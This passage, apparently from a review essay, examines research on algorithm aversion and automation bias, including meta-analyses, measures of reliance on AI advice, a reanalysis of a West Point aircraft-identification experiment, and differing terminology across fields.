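| Forecast the chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict what someone would think of a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues described the dating task to 119 researchers, most of them recruited through a mailing list on judgment and decision-making. On average, these researchers wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

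Seventy people who worked in US national security and 301 people recruited online guessed a weight from a photograph and forecast business and political events. The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from the algorithm. The professionals seem to have been averse to advice in general, much like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, who gave AI predictions too little weight.

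People can rely on an algorithm more than on a person and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, 671 participants learned that the advice they received came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. Someone who wants to be accurate should usually average their own guess with another person's, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. An average of 314 guesses is so much more accurate than one guess that its ideal weight is close to 1. The participants gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm.

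### Why the experiments disagree

What participants knew about the algorithm explains much of the disagreement. Those in Logg's experiments never learned how accurate it was. Neither did the 2015 participants who hadn't seen the model perform, and they either preferred the model or split about evenly. The 2015 paper's main finding is that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing its errors, though later writers often cite it as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Seeing errors may not always have this effect. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice on logic problems after seeing it make a mistake.

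People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or someone else's. Logg and colleagues tested this with the 2015 airline task, leaving out the practice rounds. Of 206 people choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% of the 197 people choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but people had more confidence in themselves than in another participant. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence. Overconfidence can't explain the effect of seeing errors, though, because that effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's judgment.

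The type of task also affects how much people trust algorithms. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) asked people how much they would trust an algorithm and a well-qualified human with each of 26 tasks. People trusted the human significantly more on 77% of the tasks. Other participants rated how objective each task was out of 100, from 22 for recommending music to 78 for piloting a plane. Bo, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Does GPT Distrust Algorithms?*, put the same trust questions to language models and compared the answers with the human results.

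People trusted algorithms more with more objective tasks (a correlation of 0.47). But the gap between trust in humans and trust in algorithms was only slightly smaller for those tasks (−0.27), probably because people trusted humans more with them as well. Objectivity can't be the only influence, because the largest gap was for writing a news article, which people rated as much more objective than recommending a film.

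Participants in Logg's dating experiment predicted how a stranger would rate someone, and those in the song task predicted chart positions. Neither task asked about their own taste, so the results don't necessarily contradict the idea that people reject algorithms for subjective tasks. People may accept an algorithm's forecast of what others will like and still prefer a friend's recommendation of a film. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes.

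The studies also differ in the quality of the human alternative. Castelo and colleagues compared algorithms with well-qualified people, while most of Logg's participants compared them with other participants. A person can, without contradiction, rank a doctor above an unfamiliar algorithm and the algorithm above a random member of the public. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments that others had cited as evidence that patients always prefer a human. Patients preferred the human when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better.

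### What the 2025 meta-analyses show

By 2025 there were enough experiments for several teams to combine them statistically. To compare studies that use different scales, they express each result as an effect size. A common one is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's responses vary:

d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation.

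A negative d means that people responded less favourably to the AI, and a d of zero means no difference.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average, it found a small aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people judging a human would give a rating above the average rating for the AI, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

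Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why people prefer AI in some studies and humans in others. According to their capability–personalization framework, people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than humans and that the decision needn't be tailored to the individual. If either condition fails, they prefer a human. Someone might accept an algorithm's forecast of product demand because both conditions hold, but want a human therapist because therapy has to fit the patient. Across 442 effect sizes from 163 studies, the average d was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise.

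The finding about capability isn't very surprising, since one would expect people to prefer whichever adviser they think is better. The finding about personalization is more informative. It fits the difference between predicting other people's tastes and getting a recommendation for oneself, and it may help explain why patients sometimes resist medical AI.

The two meta-analyses have conflicting results for robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots and other AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The teams selected different studies and grouped them differently, and an average over many kinds of robot may depend heavily on which kinds it includes.

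Zehnle and colleagues also claim that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their main evidence is that the effects were smaller in studies with greater ecological validity, meaning closer resemblance to real life. For example, a person might object to an AI travel agent in a written scenario but happily use one that finds a cheap flight. The experiments on adjustable forecasts also show that a detail of the procedure can matter a lot. But realistic studies may also differ from artificial ones in their products and participants, so comparing them can't prove that the method caused the difference. Aversion in a scenario may also be real but too weak to outweigh a low price or a convenient service.

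Algorithm aversion has weakened over time. Zehnle and colleagues analysed two decades of experiments and found that responses to AI became less negative, and that the average approached zero in the most recent years. The change was clearest in judgments of the AI's competence and performance. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) analysed 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people and also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. The agreement is reassuring, though the two analyses probably included some of the same studies.

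People may have become more comfortable with AI, or the AI may have improved. If people rated AI's performance higher because it became more accurate, their underlying attitude to algorithms may not have changed. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating an old experiment with the same algorithm, the same instructions and new participants. The meta-analyses also can't show how people respond to systems released since the experiments.

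Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, looked instead at attempts to reduce aversion. They combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people use an algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55 on Hedges' g, a version of d that corrects for small samples. The approaches they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

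Both of these could increase the use of a bad algorithm as easily as a good one, because neither gives people direct information about the algorithm's accuracy. Increasing use is only worthwhile if people's decisions also improve. Decisions did improve with the adjustable forecasts, since the people who could adjust them made smaller errors and earned more.

### When is it reasonable to reject a better algorithm?

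Although researchers often describe algorithm aversion as an irrational bias, the term also covers cases where preferring the human may be sensible. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that people use it even when the human is better than the algorithm, or when nobody knows which is better. When the algorithm is better, they say only that rejecting it "appears to be" a mistake, because there may be a good reason to favour a human in the particular case.

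One possible reason is that the person doesn't know the algorithm is better. Participants in the model group of the 2015 experiment saw the model's large errors but not their own. In the practice rounds, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average. If the students' true results were spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who answered 50 every time would have been off by an average of 25. It was reasonable for participants to be unimpressed by the model, but they were wrong to assume that they could do better, since their own forecasts were off by about 27.

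The airline model was much better, with an average error of about four ranks, compared with about eight for the participants. The effect of seeing errors was smaller in that task. This fits the idea that people were partly responding to how good the model looked, though the two tasks differed in other ways.

People who saw both forecasters had less excuse for not knowing which was better. Many of them may have expected to improve, because participants thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. But they didn't improve much. In one study, 206 people who saw both sets of forecasts had an average error of 29.1 percentiles in the practice rounds and 28.6 in the paid rounds, compared with about 22.6 for the model both times.

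People can also reasonably care about something other than average error. Suppose one forecaster is always off by 6, while another is exactly right half the time and off by 16 otherwise. The second has a larger average error (8) but is the better choice if only exact answers win a prize. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti in which people cared more about the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 than about the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. They were willing to pay extra for a model with a higher chance of a perfect answer, even when its average performance and their expected earnings were the same.

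This can make it sensible to prefer an erratic human to a consistent algorithm, but it doesn't justify the choices in the 2015 experiments, where people earned more under the payment rules by using the model.

An algorithm that is better on average may still be worse for a particular person. Suppose software diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 85%, but for patients with a rare condition the software is right only 60% of the time and doctors 80%. A patient who knows they have that condition should choose the doctor. An expert may also know something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a number in the patient's record is a typing error. The 2015 experiments ruled out such an advantage by giving the person and the model the same information. But experts may see such exceptions too often. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, people who adjust an algorithm's forecasts often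 make them worse.

Finally, some people value making a decision themselves or having a human make it. Sunstein and Gaffe list a desire for control and moral objections to judgment by algorithms among the causes of aversion. People may accept a small loss of accuracy to keep control. In the first 2015 experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38, so a participant who relied on their own judgment gave up about 40 cents, which the satisfaction of being right without help might be worth.

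Whether it is fair to give up accuracy for control also depends on who is harmed by a bad decision. Someone who ignores an algorithm when planning a holiday lives with the result. When a doctor rejects more accurate software in order to stay in control, the harm falls on the patient, who may not know that the software gave different advice.

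## Are algorithm aversion and automation bias opposites?

Many writers treat algorithm aversion and automation bias as opposite ends of one scale, which runs from people who reject a machine's advice even when it is right to people who accept it even when it is wrong. In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) call these extremes "opposition" and "loafing", and place the ideal, "algorithmic vigilance", at a mid-point between them. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of how people and AI systems work together, also describes users as caught on a spectrum between aversion and bias.

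*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* traces the idea that they are opposites to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 distinction between misuse and disuse of automation, which it describes as opposite failures. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* says that automation bias makes people trust an algorithm too much, while algorithm aversion lowers their trust.

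If there is only one scale, any remedy for one error risks causing the other. A hospital that trained its radiologists to doubt the software would catch more of the software's false marks, but the radiologists would also dismiss more marks on real cancers. The hospital would first need to know whether its staff trust the software too much or too little. Zerilli and colleagues expect that reducing aversion will matter more in the long run than reducing people's appreciation of algorithms.

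The middle of the scale is a problem for this view, though. Suppose the software is right in half of the cases where it disagrees with the radiologist. A radiologist who decides those cases by tossing a coin will follow about half of its advice, and so will a radiologist who spots every error. Both land in the middle of the scale, although only the second is vigilant. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record whether each piece of advice was right, which the most common measures of reliance don't include.

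### How researchers measure reliance

The agreement rate is the share of cases where the final decision matches the advice. It is easy to calculate and doesn't require people to answer before seeing the advice, but it includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without it.

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advised answer. Some researchers divide the number of switches by all cases instead, which gives a lower figure.

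For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If someone first guesses 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, so those cases are excluded. With yes-or-no answers, each disagreement scores 0 or 1, so the average weight equals the switch rate.

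Eckhardt and colleagues counted the measures used in 71 studies of AI reliance. Some studies used more than one.

| Measure | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 29 |
| Weight of advice | 12 |
| Switch rate | 11 |
| Survey questions | 10 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 7 |
| Manual override | 3 |
| Appropriateness of reliance | 2 |

The remaining studies used interviews, delegation of tasks and other measures. Only 36 of the 71 studies asked participants for a first answer, so the other 35 could not have calculated a switch rate or a weight of advice. The survey questions measured how much people said they had relied on the AI, not their actual behaviour. Accuracy is an indirect measure of reliance, because decisions can improve for reasons other than following advice. A few experimenters gave participants advice that was always right, which made overreliance impossible to observe.

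A high agreement rate can be hard to interpret. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an automated aid was right 87% of the time, and participants agreed with it 87% of the time. They agreed with it in 71% of the cases in which it was wrong, which implies about 89% agreement when it was right. Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but much less well than the matching 87% figures might suggest.

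### How the denominator changes the verdict

The choice of measure matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, gives a first answer to each before receiving advice, and never changes an answer that the advice supports.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Switches | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 12 |
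| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **18** | **66** |

The person's first answer matched the advice in 60 of the 100 cases, and the person switched to the advice in another 18, so the agreement rate is 78%. The switch rate is 45%, because the person switched in 18 of the 40 cases where the first answer differed from the advice. Dividing by all 100 cases would give 18%. The person's accuracy rose from 60% to 66%, although the advice alone was right 80% of the time.

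Whether this person relies on the advice too much or too little depends on what the researcher divides by.

| Method | Overreliance | Underreliance | Apparent problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions as a share of all cases | 6/100 = 6% | 18/100 = 18% | Mostly underreliance |
| Final answers matching wrong advice, or differing from right advice, as a share of each kind of advice | 16/20 = 80% | 18/80 = 22.5% | Mostly overreliance |
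| Harmful decisions as a share of the relevant disagreements | 6/10 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% | Both equally |

The 80% overreliance figure uses the looser definition, so it includes ten cases in which the person had already made the same mistake as the machine. Without those cases, it would be 6/20, or 30%.

A hospital that wants to know how many patients each type of error affects should look at the share of all cases. In this example, underreliance affected three times as many cases as overreliance, but only because the person had 30 chances to reject right advice and 10 to accept wrong advice. The share of relevant disagreements is a better measure of the person's tendencies.

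Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of this kind in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces them. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. In the example, these are 12/30 and 4/10, so both are 40%.

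These measures make it possible to state exactly when the two errors are opposites. Considering only disagreements,

overreliance + underreliance = 100% − (share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed).

Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong follows both equally often, so the term in brackets is zero and the two error rates add up to 100%. Any fall in one then means an equal rise in the other, as expected on a single scale. Someone who can tell which advice is right follows it more often than wrong advice, so the total is below 100%, and with perfect judgment it is zero.

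In the example, the total is 120%, because the person rejected 60% of the right advice and followed 60% of the wrong advice. Switching to the advice in 18 of the 40 disagreements, chosen at random, would have given a higher average accuracy of 69%. If all 18 switches had been to right advice, accuracy would have been 78% at the same switch rate.

People therefore differ at least in how readily they follow advice and in how well they judge which advice to follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* makes a similar distinction. It compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task, and separates losses caused by relying on the AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart.

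Even on a single scale of reliance, the same person can make both errors. Someone who follows half of all advice at random will make both regularly. Only someone who always or never follows the advice is sure to avoid one of them.

### Does reducing one error increase the other?

In many experiments, changes that make people follow correct AI advice more often also make them follow wrong advice more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show similar examples with explanations that show which features of a case influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance (how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct AI advice) was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with examples. But relative self-reliance (how often people kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong) was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than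 with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right, although both ranges are too wide to show by how much.

Appropriate reliance can also improve simply because people follow advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. If an AI system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will increase appropriate reliance, even if they get no better at spotting its errors.

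The trade-off can be avoided, though. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested AI in three roles: a "Recommender" that gave its answer directly, and an "Analyzer" and a "Devil's Advocate" that supported the decision less directly. The Devil's Advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and the Recommender did the reverse. Both results fit a single scale from underreliance to overreliance. But when the AI performed poorly, the Analyzer reduced both errors, which can only happen if people become better at judging the advice.

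A design change can also affect both willingness and judgment. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that greater transparency about automation can make people use it more accurately and more inclined to agree with it. A researcher who measured only agreement might mistake the second effect for automation bias.

### Different comparisons

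Besides the contrast between underreliance and overreliance, there is a difference in the questions researchers ask. Many aversion experiments compare a machine with a human to see which one people would rather use or whose advice they give more weight. Automation bias experiments more often compare people who have an aid with people who don't, to see whether the aid causes errors.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same person, and both can be correct. Suppose a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis in 5% of cases when working alone, 30% after wrong advice from software and 45% after the same wrong advice from a colleague. The doctor makes many more errors after the software's advice than when working alone, which looks like automation bias. But the doctor also gives the software's advice less weight than the colleague's, which looks like algorithm aversion.

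Algorithm aversion in the original sense would also require evidence that the software was better than the colleague. Many later researchers use the term more loosely, so a study of this doctor could easily appear under either name.

Omission errors are also hard to place on the single scale. When an aid reports nothing, an averse person has no recommendation to reject. Experiments on algorithm aversion measure choices between forecasters or responses to advice, so they have no corresponding error.

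A defender of the single scale could reply that silence is a form of advice. This works for software that assesses every case. If software examines every mammogram and leaves one unmarked, a radiologist may reasonably take the image to be healthy. Missing a cancer in that image would be ordinary overreliance, and the opposite error would be recalling a healthy woman whose image the software had correctly left unmarked. The reply works less well for a cockpit alarm that is silent for almost the whole flight, because the pilot doesn't receive thousands of separate pieces of advice that nothing is wrong. The opposite of complacency here would be checking the gauges more often than necessary, which takes time and attention but is not an error about any particular event.

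People may also respond differently when an aid flags a problem than when it flags nothing. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the AI misled the British screening readers when it failed to flag a problem, but not when it raised a false alarm. A single measure of how much they relied on the AI would not show this difference.

### The West Point experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) used a single scale for automation bias and algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. Participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst in most rounds, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn defined algorithm aversion as the opposite of automation bias and used switching answers as their main measure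 of both.

They predicted that people who knew least about AI would avoid it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew most would rely on it about the right amount. Among participants who received AI advice, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for those with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

The curve has the predicted shape, but the switch rate can't support Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation of it. If a rate of 20% indicates aversion, 16% should indicate even more aversion, yet they interpret it as well-judged reliance. Their appendix has better evidence, comparing switches that corrected an error with switches that introduced one. Among people with little confidence in their own ability at the task, corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% of these switches as their background in AI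 increased.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten timed rounds, in which the researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. To compare automation bias and algorithm aversion, they used AI advice from the five easier rounds, where the pictures contained enough information to check it.

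| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Coded trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The researchers counted it as automation bias when people followed wrong advice and as algorithm aversion when they rejected right advice. They concluded that the cadets showed less automation bias than the public but similar aversion, and that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

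The percentages are shares of all coded trials, including those in which the error was impossible, as following wrong advice is when the advice is right. Because about half of the advice was wrong, the rate of automation bias among trials with wrong advice is roughly twice as high. The paper's estimates for those trials, adjusted for practice scores and other differences, are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

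A more serious problem with the aversion figures is that the researchers defined "following" advice as switching to it. Participants whose first answer was already correct had no reason to switch when they received correct advice, so they would count as averse to an algorithm they agreed with.

The paper describes selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests that the totals also include those in which it didn't. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them. That makes about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 in the table. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519, compared with 516 in the table. If the researchers had kept only disagreements, the totals should have been much smaller.

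The number of supposed rejections supports the same conclusion. About 258 of the cadets' trials should have had correct advice, and the researchers coded 229 as aversion. If all of these were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of the trials with correct advice. Someone guessing would be wrong only half the time, and the cadets had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly.

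The figures of 44.4% and 45.1% therefore almost certainly mix people who rejected correct advice with people who already agreed with it. They can't show how often either group rejected correct advice, that the two groups were equally averse, or that aversion was more common than automation bias.

A rough recalculation suggests that the cadets kept a wrong answer about half the time when they disagreed with correct advice, and the public about 80% of the time, if first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds. But those rounds had no time limit, so the cadets were probably less accurate in the experiment itself. If they had guessed, their figure would be about 78%, almost the same as the public's. The first answers from the experiment would be needed to tell whether the cadets were much less likely than the public to reject correct advice or about equally likely.

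The difference in automation bias is more convincing. The cadets were probably right more often at first, which gave them more opportunities to abandon a right answer, but they did so less often. Military training may not explain this, because the cadets were also better at the task, had more experience with AI and took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022. The statistical adjustments account for some of these differences but can't rule them all out as explanations.

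The experiment can also be used to compare AI advice with human advice, which is closer to what most aversion researchers study. The cadets switched in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. (The paper's summary tables give overall switch rates about twice as high, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) This comparison shows no sign of algorithm aversion in either group, although the table reports aversion in almost half of all trials.

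Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone may keep their first answer out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the AI. They also reject a simple version of the single scale. They think high automation bias rules out high aversion, but low automation bias doesn't imply aversion. However, if the terms refer to outcomes, as they do in the table, a person can be high in both. The person in the invented example of 100 decisions followed the AI in 60% of the disagreements where it was wrong and rejected its advice in 60% of those where it was right.

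### Do people only resist giving up the decision?

In *We and It*, a review of 118 experiments on how people interact with machines, Chugunova and Sele (2020) offer another way to reconcile the findings. They propose that people welcome a machine's support but resist letting it make the decision. Algorithm aversion would then appear when people have to hand over a decision, and algorithm appreciation and automation bias when they keep the final say.

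Several results fit this idea. Dietvorst and colleagues found that far more people chose a model when they could adjust its forecasts. In a series of medical experiments that Chugunova and Sele describe, patients' resistance to AI disappeared when it supported a human doctor instead of replacing one. In another study of a moral decision in medicine, people preferred a doctor advised by a computer over a doctor or a computer deciding alone. Chugunova and Sele warn that their hypothesis rests on relatively few studies.

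Algorithm aversion and automation bias may be responses to different situations. A manager might show algorithm aversion by refusing to let software choose whom to hire and insisting on approving each candidate personally, then show automation bias by approving everyone the software recommends.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested the idea with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich. Participants predicted how well American high-school students had done on a maths test. They could use predictions from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. In one group, the chosen prediction became the participant's final answer. In the other, participants could change it as much as they liked.

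Participants chose the model 66% of the time even when they had to accept its prediction unchanged. Letting them adjust the prediction raised this by seven percentage points. Some control therefore made the model more attractive, as the proposal predicts, but most people were willing to use it without any.

This is evidence against a special reluctance to hand decisions to machines, at least for this task and these technology-friendly students. It doesn't show that people are happy to give up decisions in general, because participants who couldn't make adjustments had to give up the decision whichever source they chose. In the earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the alternative to the model was the participant's own forecast, so choosing the model meant giving up control. This may be why the option to adjust had a much larger effect there. Some of the resistance that Chugunova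 and Sele describe may therefore be reluctance to hand a decision to anyone.

Other results don't fit the proposal. In the airline experiment by Logg and colleagues, most people chose an algorithm's estimate over their own. People also sometimes resist advice even when they keep full control. Chugunova and Sele mention a study of managers at a clothing retailer who tended to reject a computer's advice on price reductions. They also mention an experiment in which people gave more weight to investment advice from humans than to a statistical forecast. Control over the decision is therefore only one influence among several.

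Sele and Chugunova's experiment also shows that people can want control and use it badly. Participants who could adjust the predictions changed 63% of them, and their final answers were slightly less accurate than those of participants who couldn't (an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4). They adjusted predictions with large errors less often than those with small errors (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts. They had the same information as the model and received no feedback, so they may have been unable to recognise the worst predictions. In such a situation, letting people overrule a machine gives them a reason to accept its help but does little to protect them from its mistakes.

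### When "opposites" is accurate

For a single piece of advice, overreliance and underreliance are opposites, because nobody can wrongly accept and wrongly reject the same recommendation. They are also opposites in practice when a warning, an explanation or a training course changes how readily people follow advice without improving their judgment of it. Researchers can check for this by measuring both errors as shares of the relevant disagreements. If one falls while the other rises, a single scale from underreliance to overreliance fairly describes the intervention's effect.

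The word "opposites" is misleading as a description of people, because a person can make both errors often or few of either, depending on their judgment. It is also misleading for algorithm aversion and automation bias as researchers have studied them, because the same person can easily prefer human advice and fail to check a machine's work. Low automation bias is therefore not evidence of aversion, and a study that measures only one can't be used to estimate the other.

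## What do different fields call the same behaviour?

Suppose a hiring algorithm scores a job applicant at 62 out of 100 and the recruiter changes the score to 75. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 people review applicants' scores in this way. They treated more changes as less reliance on the algorithm. If a sales planner changed a computer's forecast, forecasting researchers would call it a judgmental adjustment. If a doctor dismissed a computer's warning, medical researchers would call it an alert override. Psychologists might say all three discounted advice.

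The table lists characteristic terms from nine fields. The boundaries are loose, because researchers borrow words from each other.

| Field | Following too much | Following too little | The machine | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors | Misuse, complacency | Disuse | Automation, aid, alarm | Omission and commission errors |
| Medicine | Automation bias | Alert override, alert fatigue | Clinical decision support | Override rate, errors after wrong advice |
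| Forecasting | Anchoring on the forecast | Judgmental adjustment | Statistical forecast | Size of the adjustment, change in forecast error |
| Accounting | Overreliance on a decision aid | Non-reliance, algorithm aversion | Decision aid | How far the auditor's judgment reflects the advice |
| Psychology | Overweighting advice | Advice discounting | Adviser, algorithm | Weight of advice |
| Marketing | Algorithm appreciation | AI resistance, AI aversion | AI provider, recommender | Choice, willingness to use or pay |
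| Robotics | Overtrust | Undertrust | Robot | Whether the person follows the robot |
| Public administration | Automation bias | Selective adherence (following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype) | Algorithmic advice | Share of advice followed, compared between groups |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance | Underreliance | AI, model | Agreement rate, switch rate |

"Judgmental adjustment" is a more neutral term than "algorithm aversion", which suggests a mistake before anyone has checked whether the change improved the result. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners could change the software's predictions. Large adjustments tended to make the forecasts more accurate, while small ones often made them worse, and "judgmental adjustment" covers both.

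An alert override can also be right or wrong. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. These rates overstate underreliance, because some alerts concern drug combinations that pose no danger to the particular patient, and a doctor should dismiss those. Medical researchers use a different term, automation bias, for following a wrong alert, as the students did in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

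The measures depend on the work people do. Auditors have to judge whether managers' estimates, such as how many loans will go unpaid, are reasonable. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted such an estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist, which suggests that they gave the AI less weight. In psychology, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how far people moved their estimates towards another person's. They called the tendency to favour one's own estimate "egocentric discounting", a term that originally had nothing to do with machines.

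Marketing researchers study what customers will accept. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from AI than from a human provider, partly because they expected AI to overlook what was unique about them. The researchers called this "resistance". Their participants were choosing a service, so they did not yet have any advice to follow or reject.

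Robotics researchers usually call following a robot too much "overtrust", which describes an attitude, even when they recorded behaviour. Robinette and colleagues (2016) used the word after observing where people walked in a staged fire emergency. All 26 participants followed a robot towards an exit, although half had just seen it guide someone badly. In human-computer interaction, by contrast, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* explicitly defines overreliance as an action rather than a feeling or attitude. The definition includes accepting a wrong answer and handing a task to a system when one shouldn't.

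### Jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists have names for two mistakes that such vocabulary encourages. In 1904, Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927, Truman Kelley described the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ because their names differ.

*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) illustrates the jingle and jangle fallacies with examples from personality research. Two questionnaires may both be labelled measures of "orderliness", although one asks people whether they do unexpected things and the other whether they can never find anything. A researcher who treats the two scores as interchangeable commits the jingle fallacy, because a spontaneous person may still be tidy. "Grit" and "conscientiousness" sound like different traits, but a questionnaire for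 either may include the statement "I finish whatever I begin". A researcher who treats them as distinct because of their names commits the jangle fallacy.

Research on reliance also contains examples of jangle, where the same behaviour goes by different names. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues let people move a statistical model's forecasts up or down by a few percentiles. Forecasting researchers would call these changes judgmental adjustments, but the paper presents the experiment as a study of algorithm aversion. The different names could mislead a reader into thinking that the two literatures have different subjects.

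Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that researchers have worried too much about jangle (different names for the same thing) and too little about jingle (the same name for different things). One reason is that jangle is easier to detect. If people who score high on one questionnaire also score high on another, ordinary statistics will show the overlap. Readers have no comparable way to detect jingle between two papers.

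### What counts as algorithm aversion?

"Algorithm aversion" is a good candidate for the jingle fallacy. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, by Filiz, Judek and colleagues, compares how researchers have defined algorithm aversion. Their earlier working paper, *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (2021), quotes 24 definitions, which differ on whether the algorithm must be better than the human, whether the person must have seen it make a mistake, and whether aversion is an attitude or a behaviour.

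The table below compares definitions, including those by Dietvorst and colleagues (from the 2018 journal version of their paper on adjustable forecasts), Commerford and colleagues, De-Arteaga and colleagues, Ku, and Niszczota and Kaszás, as well as the one that Filiz and colleagues adopt themselves.

| Definition | Must the algorithm be better? | Must the person have seen an error? | What counts as aversion |
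|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) | Yes | Must have learned that it is imperfect | Failing to use it |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) | No | Must have seen that it can be wrong | Ignoring its recommendations |
| Commerford and colleagues (2019) | No, the advice is identical | No | Giving its advice less weight than a person's |
| Ku (2019) | Yes | No | Distrusting it |
| Niszczota and Kaszás (2020) | No | No | Preferring a human's advice |
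| Filiz and colleagues | Yes, and the person must know it | No | Not using it |

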